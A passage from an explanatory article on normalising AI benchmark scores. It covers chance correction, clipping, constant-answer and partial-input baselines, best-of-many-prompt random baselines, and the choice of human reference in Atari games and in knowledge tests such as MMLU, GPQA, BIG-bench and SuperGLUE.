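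The know-or-guess model justifies this reversal. To gain 10 raw points on a two-option test, a system must learn the answers to 20 more questions in every 100, because it would have guessed half of them correctly anyway. However, the correction multiplies random error by the same factor as real gains. With 100 questions, a guesser's raw accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points on two options and 3 points on ten. After the correction, these become 10 and 3.3 points, so the noisier test also gets the larger weight.

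Dividing accuracy by the chance rate favors tests with more options. On this scale, a guesser scores 1 and a perfect system scores the number of options, so the maximum is 2 on a two-option test and 4 on a four-option test. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao et al., 2025) uses this method to compare 12 abilities, such as understanding that hidden objects continue to exist. Its questions have two to four options, in proportions that vary by ability.

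Dividing accuracy by the chance rate gives a score of 1.8 to a system with 90% accuracy on two options and 2.4 to one with 60% on four, although their chance-corrected accuracies are 80% and 46.7%. This weights each raw point by k, the number of options. In the example above, A's mean is 3.3 and B's is 3.8, so B leads again.

Li and colleagues also report raw accuracies. On both scales, the models do better at abilities children acquire late than at those they acquire early. This finding does not depend on the division, but the size of the gap between two abilities may.

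### Partial knowledge, unequal options and missing answers

A test-taker who doesn't know an answer can often rule out some of the options. Someone who eliminates two wrong options out of four on every question and then guesses gets 50% right on average, for a chance-corrected accuracy of 33.3%. Under the know-or-guess model, that score means the test-taker knows a third of the answers, although they are sure of none. Partial knowledge can also lower a score. If a wrong option matches a common mistake, people who make that mistake choose it more often than guessers do, and can score below the chance rate.

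The options can also help a system find the answer without the skill the test is supposed to measure. In *STEER-ME*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) asked language models economics questions, including how much labor or capital a company should use to maximize its profit. In every correct response the researchers spot-checked, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet inserted each option into the profit formula and chose the one that gave the highest profit, instead of deriving the answer.

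GPT-4o scored 33.2% when it saw the four options while reasoning, and 27.1% when it saw them only afterwards. Correcting for chance lowers these scores to 10.9% and 2.8%. The correction removes credit for random guesses, but not for working backwards from the options. None of the models tested got more than 10% right when they had to write their own answers.

When a test's questions have different numbers of options, its designers must decide when to apply the correction for guessing. Fan and colleagues use four to eight options per question and correct each question separately. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one loses 1 / (k − 1) points, where k is the number of options. That penalty is 0.33 points with four options and 0.14 with eight. Random guessing averages zero on every question, but the difference between a right and a wrong answer is about 17% larger with four options than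 with eight.

Refusals and unreadable answers cause a different error. If a share u of the responses is unusable and the rest are random guesses, the accuracy is (1 − u) / k, and

c = −u / (k − 1)

A system that guesses scores below zero if some of its responses cannot be matched to an option and are marked wrong, and the loss is largest on two-option tests. Li and colleagues' software failed to match 53.0% of responses when it required identical text, and 6.5% when it combined templates with several language models as judges. At the 53.0% failure rate, a system that guesses would score −17.7% on four-option questions and −53.0% on two-option questions. At the 6.5% rate, it would score −2.2% and −6.5%.

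Whether to count a response that doesn't choose a valid option as wrong depends on the purpose of the test. A refusal doesn't help a user who needs an answer, so zero credit is reasonable. To measure knowledge, Raman and colleagues count the valid option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. They separately report how often the model's first choice was not a valid option, so readers can still see formatting failures even though these don't affect the accuracy figure.

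The scoring rule can also change the chance rate. Li and colleagues ask each k-option question k times, rotating the options so that the correct one appears once in every position. They average the results, which leaves the chance rate at 1/k. If they instead required a correct answer in every rotation, the zero would have to change to (1/k)^k, the probability that independent guesses are all correct. That probability is 25% for two options and 0.4% for four.

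### The Open LLM Leaderboard and clipping at zero

Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* explains how the company corrected for chance on its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks language models on six benchmarks. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, a raw 60% becomes the 46.7% calculated above. The lower baseline is 0 for MATH, which requires written solutions to mathematics problems, and for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, because random text would almost never pass. A raw point on GPQA therefore adds a third more to the normalized score than a raw point on MATH.

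MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, has three parts with two, five and three options. Hugging Face corrects each part for chance before averaging. In its example, raw accuracies of 70%, 40% and 60% become 40%, 25% and 40%, with a mean of 35.0%. Averaging first and then correcting for the average chance rate would give 33.9%. The difference is small here, but the order of the two steps also affects how much each part counts. A system that gains one raw point on each part gains 1.58 points on the MuSR score.

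Hugging Face also sets any result below the chance rate to 0. This clipping avoids negative scores, which can be hard to explain to readers, but it gives guessers a positive score on average. Without clipping, their lucky and unlucky results cancel out. With clipping, the lucky results count and the unlucky ones become 0. For n questions with a chance rate of p, a guesser's average clipped score is approximately

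0.4 × √(p / ((1 − p) × n))

| Options | Average clipped score of a guesser, 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The number of times a benchmark builder clips also matters. If a benchmark has ten two-option parts with 100 questions each, clipping every part gives a guesser 4.0% on average, while clipping once, after averaging the parts, gives 1.3%. Clipping every question would score wrong answers 0 and right answers 1, which is raw accuracy with no correction for guessing.

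Clipping also removes information about weak systems. On *MUSEBENCH*, which doesn't clip scores, GLM-4.5v scored −3.0% on visual arts and −4.3% on games when it received transcripts of the audio. The standard error is about 1.3 points for the whole benchmark and larger for a single category, so both results could come from unlucky guessing. A score further below zero would suggest unreadable answers or misleading options, and clipping it to 0 would hide that. A benchmark builder who doesn't want negative numbers in a public table can average the unclipped scores and clip only the displayed total.

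Zero isn't always the right lower baseline for tests whose questions can have several correct options. *MUSEBENCH* also contains questions with two to four correct options, and a model must select exactly the right set to get one right. Random selection succeeds on 6.0% of them, so VideoRFT's 8.2%, which Fan and colleagues report without correcting for chance, is only slightly better than guessing.

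### How much the correction changes results

Hugging Face explains its method but doesn't compare the leaderboard's rankings before and after the change. The two-system example shows that the ranking can change when tests have different numbers of options, but not how often this happens in practice.

Such a change is easy to misattribute. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) ranked six small Norwegian language models with two evaluation setups, one of which used chance correction, and got largely opposite orders (the rank correlation was −0.6, where −1 is a complete reversal). But the setups also differed in how they presented questions, measured success, adjusted for answer length and averaged across tasks, so the comparison can't show how much of the reversal came from the correction.

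Their main experiment, which covers 26 models with 2 billion parameters each and 80 tasks in four languages, gives better evidence about the correction itself. The researchers looked for scores that rise steadily during training, stand out clearly from chance and rank the models consistently from one stage of training to the next. For accuracy, clipped chance correction and leaving scores unscaled both did clearly better than two methods that set baselines from the models' own scores. In tests on three larger models, with several kinds of score, leaving scores unscaled won 56% of its comparisons and chance correction won 54%.

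These results give little reason to expect the correction to make the ranking more stable. They don't show whether the correction weights tasks more fairly, because a stable ranking can still give too much weight to the wrong tasks.

Subtracting the chance rate can also change the correlation between scores and model size, but only when researchers pool several tests. Different chance rates add variation unrelated to model size, and subtracting them removes it. On a single test, every score drops by the same amount, so the correlation stays the same.

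The correction matters most for systems close to chance. On a four-option test, a rise from 30% to 35% is only five points, but it doubles the distance from the 25% chance rate. Near a perfect score, the corrected and raw figures are almost the same.

### The best constant answer

Someone who ignores the questions can often beat random guessing by always choosing the most common correct answer. Suppose that "no" is correct on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Random guessing gets about 50 right, while always answering "no" gets 80 right. A system that answers "no" 80 times and "yes" 20 times could also get 80 right, including 10 of the 20 questions where the answer is "yes". Its normalized score would be well above zero if the lower baseline is random guessing, but exactly zero if the lower baseline is always answering "no".

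| Lower baseline | Accuracy of the baseline | Normalized score of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 60% |
| Expected agreement in Cohen's kappa | 68% | 37.5% |
| Always "no" | 80% | 0% |

Comparing the system with a constant answer is useful because it shows that 80% accuracy requires no skill on this test. But the system has some skill, because it finds half of the "yes" cases. Reporting accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" cases would show this. Alternatively, the builder could balance the answers so that the constant strategy gets only 50%.

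*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) sets zero at the accuracy of the best constant answer. The paper tests which simple computations transformers, the networks behind most language models, can learn. In one task, the model reads a string of bits and answers 1 if at least half of them are 1. Because ties count as 1, always answering 1 is correct 64% of the time with eight bits. A raw accuracy of 80% then normalizes to 45%, compared with 60% if zero were set at random guessing.

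The difference is larger in a task where the model repeatedly looks up earlier symbols in a sequence. There are five possible answers, including "none" when a lookup fails, so random guessing gets 20%. With three lookups in a sequence of eight symbols, always giving the most common answer gets 68%. A raw accuracy of 80% is 75% of the way from the random-guessing score to a perfect score, but only 37.5% of the way from 68% to a perfect score.

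This zero also changes with sequence length. At 32 symbols and above, the best constant answer gets about 25%. If a model learned only the most common answer at each length, its raw accuracy would fall from 68% to 25%, and someone might conclude that it can't handle longer inputs. Its normalized score would be 0 at every length, which correctly shows that it never learned the task.

Altabaa and colleagues set the lower baseline to 0 when the answer is a whole sequence, because a fixed sequence is rarely correct. They point out one exception, a task in which the model lists the brackets that could legally come next at every point in a string. For one version of this task, a fixed answer is correct about 25% of the time. Models that fail on long strings score between 20% and 33%, which looks like partial success without a correction.

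### Models that see only part of the question

A constant answer uses no information from the test item. Partial-input models are a stricter baseline because they can use part of the item, such as the options without the question or the text without the image. If a model does better than chance this way, the visible part contains clues to the answer. These models resemble the blind agent in Procgen, which learns to play without seeing the screen.

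Clues in a test's wording can raise scores well above random guessing. In natural language inference tests, a system has to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone. It got about 67% right on SNLI and 53% on MultiNLI, two widely used datasets, compared with about 33% for random guessing. People who wrote the contradictions had often used words such as "nobody" and "never", so the classifier could often identify them without the first sentence.

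On SNLI, a system with 90% accuracy gets a normalized score of 85% if zero is set at random guessing, and 70% if it is set at the partial-input classifier's accuracy. The second figure better measures what the system gains from seeing both sentences. But it can understate the system's ability, because a system may reason correctly about a question that also contains a clue. The zero also depends on the choice of partial-input model, since a stronger one may find clues that a simple classifier misses.

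Test designers can try to remove the clues instead. Li and colleagues require questions that nobody can answer from the text alone, and Fan and colleagues write wrong options that should look equally plausible to someone who hasn't seen the video. Raman and colleagues replace one option with "No other option is correct" and make it the right answer in 1/n of the questions with n options, so a system that always chooses it scores only at the chance rate. When this option was correct, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the profit questions fell by 20.5% and GPT-4o's by 11.2%, which suggests both had relied on recognizing the right number among the options.

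### The best of many guessers

The ordinary chance rate is the average result of one guesser. Researchers often try many prompts on the same questions and report the best result, which gives luck more opportunities. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, therefore compare the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. Let F(j) be the probability that one guesser gets at most j of n questions right. The probability that all t independent guessers get at most j right is F(j)^t, so the average accuracy of the best guesser is

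(1/n) × the sum over j from 0 to n of j × [F(j)^t − F(j − 1)^t]

The bracket is the probability that the best guesser gets exactly j questions right. With one guesser, the formula gives the ordinary chance rate. With 10 guessers and 100 two-option questions, it gives 57.5%. If the best of ten prompts scores 60% on such a test, its normalized score is 20% when zero is set at the 50% chance rate and 5.9% when zero is set at 57.5%. Luck matters less on longer tests. With 1,000 two-option questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the expected best score to reach 57.5%.

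Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 prompts on each of 16 tasks, each with at most 200 questions. They used six language models with about 7 billion parameters, storing the weights at low precision (4 bits) to save memory. These models were weak even in 2024. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance rate in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%), it did not beat the best score expected from the random guessers. Five of the 16 tasks accounted for 51 of the 56 cases, so the problem was concentrated in tasks that the models could barely do.

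The effect was smaller in published results from other researchers. In two sets of experiments with ten prompts per task, 3.3% and 6.0% of the results above ordinary chance failed the stricter comparison. In a third, with 320 prompt formats and 1,000 questions per task, 9.8% failed. This baseline would change little on many older tests, where current models score far above chance, but it still matters for new tests that are small and very difficult.

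The stricter baseline applies only to the questions that researchers used to choose the prompt. If they then test the chosen prompt once on new questions, they should compare its score with the ordinary chance rate. Yauney and Mimno checked how well each baseline predicted whether a prompt would beat chance on new questions. The ordinary baseline was right slightly more often, 82% of the time against 79%, but it wrongly predicted success much more often. Readers can calculate the stricter baseline only if they know how many prompts the researchers tried. In a random sample of 20 papers from a 2023 conference, three stated that they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave the number tried.

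## The human reference in games

The upper baseline in a game depends on which human sets it. In H.E.R.O., random play earns 1,027 points. The beginner in Bellemare's study scored 6,087, DeepMind's games tester scored 30,826, and the world record is 1,000,000. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports 40,677 points for its agent, DreamerV3. The agent's normalized score is 784% against the beginner, 133% against the tester and 4% against the record holder.

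### DeepMind's tester

In 2015, DeepMind published results for its deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. For comparison, a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours and then played it about 20 times, for at most five minutes each time. The human score for each game was the average of those attempts.

The tester used the same emulator as DQN, at normal speed, and could not pause, save or reload. DeepMind also turned off the sound, because DQN received only images. These rules made the comparison fairer, but the scores are still a limited measure of human ability. They come from one professional game tester, who was not necessarily an expert at any of these games, and they don't show how much scores vary from person to person.

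DeepMind set its threshold for human-level play at an HNS of 75%, which DQN reached in 29 of the 49 games. An agent could therefore count as human-level in a game even if its score fell short of the tester's by a quarter of the gap between the random and human baselines.

Researchers still use this reference. Lu and colleagues used it in 2026 and note that DeepMind distributes the same values with DQN Zoo, its collection of reference agents. The list has changed since 2015 and now covers 57 games, with different values for some of them. In Boxing, the tester's score was 4.3 in the original table and is 12.1 in the current list, while random play scores 0.1 in both. This change widened the gap between human and random scores from 4.2 to 12 points, which cut the game's weight in an average by almost two-thirds.

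### World records as the upper baseline

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) compares the tester's scores with world records from Twin Galaxies, a website that registers video game records. It includes records for 58 of 61 games. On the tester's scale, the records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Rainbow, a DeepMind agent that combines six improvements to DQN, has a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%. In a typical game, Rainbow therefore scores well above the tester but far below the human record.

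The median is a better guide to this gap because one game dominates the mean. With Hafner and colleagues' reference scores, the records average 123,001% on the tester's scale, and Video Pinball contributes about 111,000 of those percentage points. Its record is 89 million points, while the tester scored only 1,411 points more than random play. Toromanoff and colleagues measured a slightly lower random score in that game, which increases the difference between the tester's score and random play and largely explains why their mean is lower.

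With the records as the upper baseline, Rainbow's published scores have a median of 4.2% and a mean of 24.1%, and they exceed the record in only two games. Toromanoff and colleagues conclude that earlier claims of superhuman play on Atari may be wrong.

For a single game, it is easy to convert between the two scales. If r is the random score, h the tester's score and w the world record, then

record-normalized score = HNS × (h − r) / (w − r)

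The fraction on the right is the tester's position on the record scale. In Bank Heist, where the player robs banks while escaping the police, random play scores 14.2, the tester scored 753.1 and the record is 82,058. The fraction is 738.9 / 82,043.8, or 0.9%. The table applies this fraction to two results for MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game. DeepMind originally reported 1,279 points, and Hafner and colleagues list 1,077 for training limited to 200 million frames.

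| Bank Heist result | Points | Tester = 100% | Record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | 753.1 | 100% | 0.9% |
| MuZero, 200 million frames | 1,077 | 144% | 1.3% |
| MuZero, original result | 1,279 | 171% | 1.5% |
| World record | 82,058 | 11,104% | 100% |

Both figures for the original result are correct. The 171% means MuZero beat someone with two hours of practice, and the 1.5% means it was far below the best human play. Toromanoff and colleagues saw how an agent can get stuck at a low level in this game. Their agent found that bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and it kept collecting the same one until time ran out.

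### Four summaries of one agent

Hafner and colleagues summarize DreamerV3's results on 57 games in four ways. All four use the same raw scores.

| Summary over 57 games | Tester | DreamerV3 | World records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, tester = 100% | 100% | 830% | 3,716% |
| Mean, tester = 100% | 100% | 3,381% | 123,001% |
| Mean, record = 100% | 13% | 74% | 100% |
| Mean, record = 100%, each game capped at 100% | 13% | 38% | 100% |

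Depending on the measure, DreamerV3 is either 34 times as far above random play as the tester or a little over a third of the way from random play to the records. The first two rows differ because a few very high scores raise the mean. The drop from 3,381% to 74% comes from using the records instead of the tester's scores as the human reference.

The drop from 74% to 38% comes from capping the few games in which DreamerV3 far exceeds the record. For example, it scored 614,065 points in Up N Down against a record of 82,840, which normalizes to 745%. Results above the record in five games (Up N Down, Star Gunner, Time Pilot, Name This Game and Assault) account for about 34 of the 36 percentage points that the cap removes. Without the cap, a few huge wins make up for many low scores, so a reader might wrongly take 74% to mean that the agent is usually close to the record.

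Agent57, a DeepMind agent from 2020, has a mean record-normalized score of 126% in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021). Yet at least 35 of the 57 records had not been broken by any agent in the review. A mean above 100% on this scale doesn't show that an agent beats most records, so it is useful to report the number of broken records too.

### Unequal headroom

Some games leave far more room for improvement above the tester's score than others. The next table shows the tester's score on the record scale and the record on the tester's scale.

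| Game | Tester, if record = 100% | Record, if tester = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 92% | 108% |
| Pong | 85% | 118% |
| Freeway | 78% | 128% |
| Private Eye | 68% | 146% |
| Krull | 1.0% | 9,602% |
| Bank Heist | 0.9% | 11,104% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.4% | 25,650% |

In Skiing, the player has to get down a slope through all the gates as fast as possible. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) explains that the only reward comes at the end and depends on the elapsed time, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate. Scores are therefore negative, and closer to zero is better. Random play scores −17,098, the tester −4,337 and the record holder −3,272. The tester came so close to the record that matching it gives a normalized score of only 108%.

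A score of 105% therefore represents very different levels of play in different games. In Skiing it is 97% of the way from random play to the record, while in Bank Heist it is about 1%. An agent that plays Skiing almost perfectly has barely a higher mean HNS than one that only equals the tester, but progress in games like Bank Heist can raise the mean by thousands of percentage points.

Using records as the human reference gives every game the same 100% target, but the wider spans between random and human scores also change the games' weights. Replacing the tester's score with the record divides Bank Heist's weight by 111 and Skiing's by 1.08, so Skiing's weight relative to Bank Heist's grows about a hundredfold. This increases the effect of Skiing scores, which are poor for many agents. DreamerV3 scored −29,965 on Skiing, far worse than random play. That score normalizes to −101% on the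 tester's scale and −93% on the record scale.

### Problems with world records

A record is a poor match for an agent's score because it is the single best game anyone has registered. Toromanoff and colleagues average an agent's score over 100 games, and the tester's score is also an average, of about 20 attempts. An agent that played exactly as well as the record holder usually does would still average below 100%.

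Records also come from people who specialize in a game and play it for hours. Toromanoff and colleagues, who favor records, acknowledge that people would not have set them in 30 minutes, the usual limit for agents. A low record-normalized score may therefore reflect the time limit as well as the agent's skill.

The list of records has gaps too. Toromanoff and colleagues found none for Double Dunk, Elevator Action or Tennis. They calculated four others, including the one for Skiing, from records that gave a time or distance instead of a score. Later lists fill in more values, and Fan presents a complete set for 57 games. Hafner and colleagues list a record of 21 for Tennis. With that value, an agent that never serves and finishes on 0 still gets 53%, down from 154% when the tester's score is the reference.

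In seven games, including Asterix and Seaquest, the listed record is 999,999 or 1,000,000. These look like limits of the score counter, so they may understate what the record holders could do. In Asterix, the emulator subtracts a million points when the score reaches a million. Toromanoff and colleagues' agent played almost perfectly and passed this point many times, but its final score was an arbitrary number between 0 and 1 million, so a weaker agent could have finished with a higher score.

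### Time limits

Some agents never die in easy games such as Atlantis, so their scores grow in proportion to the time limit. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, such an agent scores about six times as high with a 30-minute limit as with a 5-minute limit. Suppose that such an agent earns 30,000 points a minute at Atlantis. The table uses Hafner and colleagues' reference scores of 12,850 for random play, 29,028 for the tester and 10,604,840 for the record.

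| Time allowed | Points | Tester = 100% | Record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 150,000 | 848% | 1.3% |
| 30 minutes | 900,000 | 5,484% | 8.4% |
| 6 hours | 10,800,000 | 66,678% | 102% |

The agent plays equally well in all three rows, but it appears far below the best human with half an hour of play and holds the record with six hours. Differences in playing time also affect the scale based on the tester, who had only five minutes per game in 2015, while later studies usually give agents 30.

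A time limit can also hide differences between strong agents. On Atlantis and Video Pinball, Rainbow and two other leading agents had almost identical published scores because all three were still playing when time ran out. Errors are also easy to make. Toromanoff and colleagues consider a published Atlantis score of 2,311,815 almost certainly wrong, since it seems impossible to earn that many points in 30 minutes.

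"Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?" proposes letting games run for up to 100 hours and stopping earlier only if the agent goes five minutes without a reward. It retrains Rainbow and its own improved version, Rainbow-IQN, and compares both with human world records under three time limits.

| Time allowed | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Records beaten | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean | Records beaten |
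|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| No limit | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

Removing the limit barely changes the medians but raises both means considerably. Part of that increase depends on a scoring convention. Rainbow-IQN was still scoring after 100 hours at Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, so its scores had no natural end, and Toromanoff and colleagues counted each as 200% of the record. These three games contribute about 10 of the 31 percentage points in Rainbow-IQN's mean, and a different cap would have changed that mean.

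Fan recommends a 30-minute limit instead of unlimited play, partly because an agent playing Kangaroo can loop forever. Toromanoff and colleagues' rule may not stop this, since they found that agents in this game keep collecting small rewards as they loop. Fan also wants to reward agents for scoring quickly, which is reasonable but doesn't fit with using records that took hours to set. In the Atlantis example, an agent that never makes a fatal mistake would get 8.4%. A better comparison would use human scores from games of the same length.

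The other test conditions also affect the score. With a 30-minute limit, Rainbow's median score relative to the records was 4.20% in its original publication and 2.61% when it was retrained under new rules. These rules added some randomness to the controls, made all 18 joystick actions available and removed the signal that the agent had lost a life. The 1.59-point drop is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules.

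### The case for the tester

DeepMind's researchers have defended the tester's scores as a mark of "reasonable performance". Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues concede that these scores may underestimate what people can achieve, but they wanted to know whether one agent could play all 57 games competently. Earlier agents had scored above 1,000% in many games but had often learned nothing in the few where they fell short of the tester. Agent57 was the first to beat the tester in every game.

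A modest human score is a better reference than a record for showing whether an agent has learned to play a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points, the tester scored 4,753 and the record is 1,219,200. On a scale set by the tester's score, an agent that never finds a reward gets 0% and one that plays as well as the tester gets 100%. On a scale set by the record, they get 0% and 0.4%, a difference too small to notice in an average over 57 games.

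The tester's score is harder to beat in some games than in others. The tester barely beat random play at Video Pinball and Double Dunk, and an agent can beat the tester's Tennis score by doing nothing. Beating the tester in all 57 games is good evidence of general ability mainly because of the games where the tester played well, such as Private Eye and Skiing.

### Choosing a human reference

The choice should follow from the question that the score is supposed to answer.

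| Question | Suitable reference |
|---|---|
| Has the agent learned to play the game competently? | The tester's score as a pass mark, in games where trivial agents fail it |
| Does the agent learn as quickly as a person? | The tester's score, with a similar amount of practice for the agent |
| How close is the agent to the best human play? | The world record, with similar playing time and a cap on each game |
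| Does the agent play better than most people? | Scores from a sample of players |

Because the tester practiced for only two hours, the human score is a poor measure of the limits of human skill, but it is useful for comparing learning speed. The Atari 100k benchmark gives agents 400,000 frames in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. DreamerV3 reaches a mean HNS of 125% under this limit but a median of only 49%, so in a typical game it learns less than the tester did in about the same time. Its median of 830% on all 57 games comes from 200 million frames per game, which Fan converts to 38.5 days of continuous play. Agent57 used 100 billion frames, or almost 53 years of play.

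Even this comparison is not entirely equal, because the tester brought prior knowledge to the game. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that people already know it is usually good to climb a ladder and bad to touch a skull, while an agent has to discover this through play.

Researchers can't answer the last question in the table with either reference, because one professional tester's average and the best score ever recorded are little evidence of how most people play. An agent that beats the tester by 10% might outscore nearly everyone with similar practice, or only half of them. To find out, researchers would have to give a group of people the same practice and playing time and report the full range of their scores.

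## The human reference in knowledge and reasoning tests

Benchmark builders usually get the human score on a written test by recruiting a group and turning its answers into a single number, whereas the human score on Atari comes from one person. They decide who takes the test, how many people to recruit, how much to pay them, how much time to allow and whether they may look things up. They also choose the statistic, which can be the average score, the best individual score, the score of a majority vote, or the share of questions that at least one person got right.

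The choice of statistic alone can change the upper baseline substantially. The table shows this effect for five people who answer yes-or-no questions independently, each with the same chance of being right.

| Each person's accuracy | Average | Majority vote of five | At least one of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 96.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 68.3% | 99.0% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.2% | 99.97% |

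The last column is nearly worthless on a test like this, because if five people answered by tossing coins, at least one of them would be right on 97% of the questions. The column is more informative on tests where a lucky guess almost never works. Real people also tend to make the same mistakes as each other, so a vote usually helps less than it does in the table.

### Crowdworkers and experts

MMLU is a test of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gives two very different human scores for it. One is 34.5%, the accuracy of workers without special training on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The paper gives no sample size with this figure.

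Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the other figure, an expert score of 89.8%, without having anyone take the test. Many of the questions come from practice material for real exams, so they used the 95th-percentile scores of people who took those exams, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. Where they had no such information, they made an educated guess. The figure therefore reflects a different top candidate in each subject, and no single person is likely to reach that level in all 57. In this respect it is more like a list of Atari world records than the score of DeepMind's tester.

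With the lower baseline at the 25% chance rate, the span is 9.5 points for crowdworkers and 64.8 points for the estimated experts.

| System | Raw accuracy | Crowdworkers = 100% | Estimated experts = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9% | 199% | 29% |
| UnifiedQA (2020) | 48.9% | 252% | 37% |
| Leading models, late 2024 | about 90% | 684% | 100% |

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure for late 2024. AI had therefore passed the crowdworker reference when the test came out, and took about four more years to reach the other human reference. The choice of reference would also change MMLU's weight in an average of several tests by a factor of almost seven. Because the gap between random and crowdworker scores is small, a small error in the crowdworker score has a large effect on normalized scores. If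 the workers had scored 37.5% instead of 34.5%, GPT-3's normalized score would fall from 199% to 151%.

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, has a similar gap between groups. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts, who could use the web. OpenAI later tested its own experts on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions. They scored just under 70% and its model o1 scored 78%, according to a news report reproduced in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. If all three human figures are applied to the Diamond questions, o1's normalized score is 589% relative to the non-experts, 133% relative to the first experts and about 118% relative to OpenAI's experts.

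Experts also make mistakes that they recognize as soon as they see the answer, and some people prefer not to count these. If experts get 65% right, treating one in ten of their errors as correct adds 3.5 points, and treating one in seven as correct adds 5, which would close the gap between the two expert groups. The adjusted score estimates how well experts could do with more care. As an upper baseline, it favors the experts if the model's own careless errors still count.

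### The average rater and the best rater

BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 language tasks from researchers at 132 institutions. A team of people who could search the internet also did the tasks, which gave the benchmark two human baselines, the average result and the best result. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a newsletter article about the benchmark, gives the scores for multiple-choice questions on Hindu mythology. The best model got about 76%, the average person about 61% and the best person 100%, while random guessing would get 25%. The model's normalized score is therefore 142% against the average person and 68% against the best person.

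Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported that the largest version of Google's PaLM did better than the average person across 58 BIG-bench tasks, after seeing five examples of each. But in BIG-bench's own evaluation, no model, including PaLM, beat the best person on any task.

The best rater's score is a high reference point for reasons that have little to do with skill. A different person can have the best result on each task, so the combined score may exceed what any one person could achieve. The best score also tends to rise with the number of raters, especially on a short task, because more raters means more chances for a lucky result. It is hard to interpret unless the benchmark's builder states how many people took each task.

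The models of 2022 looked much weaker on a third scale. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that BIG-bench also has a normalized score, on which 0 means poor performance, 100 means very good performance, and human experts are expected to score close to 100. The best models averaged less than 20 across all tasks.

The human reference also helped determine which tasks went into a later benchmark. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 BIG-bench tasks, and *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the rules for choosing them. One rule excluded every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average rater. If the rule had used the best rater instead, it would have excluded nothing, at least on the original results. Because AI trailed the average rater on all 23 tasks, the benchmark could only show AI catching up. GPT-4 later matched or beat the human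 score on 17 of them.

### Votes and small samples in SuperGLUE

The human scores for early language benchmarks combine several methods. On GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, the best system reached 88.4 by July 2019, above the 87.1 of non-expert humans. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a harder set of eight tasks and two diagnostic tests. They put average human performance at 89.8, almost 20 points above their best system. They took the human scores for four tasks from earlier papers and hired crowdworkers for the rest.

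*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how each of these scores came about. By then, at least one of the five leading systems beat the human score on six of the ten tests, and the human baseline ranked eighth overall.

| Part of SuperGLUE | People and questions | Statistic | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC (word meanings) | 300 of 1,400 test questions, in four overlapping sets | Average of four scores | Not stated |
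| MultiRC (reading) | Four native speakers, 166 items | Majority vote | Not stated |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 500 of 3,000 test questions, five answers each | Majority vote | $17 |
| ReCoRD (reading news) | 2,257 crowdworkers | Not stated | $3.60 |
| The six others | 100 questions per test, five workers each | Majority vote | $23.75 |

The average of 89.8 therefore doesn't describe any group of people. Even on the six other tests, the human score isn't that of typical crowdworkers, because Wang and colleagues admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median in a training round, then let five of them vote.

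WiC shows how much the choice between an average and a majority vote as the human score may matter. People averaged 80% on its yes-or-no questions, and the best of the five leading systems scored 77.7%. With zero set at the 50% chance rate, that system reached 92% of human level. If five such people had voted and their errors had been independent, they would have scored 94.2%, and the system would have reached 63%. People's errors surely overlap, so the figure for a real vote would lie between 63% and 92%. But WiC is one of the few tasks where humans stayed ahead, even though it used the average, which is less favorable to them.

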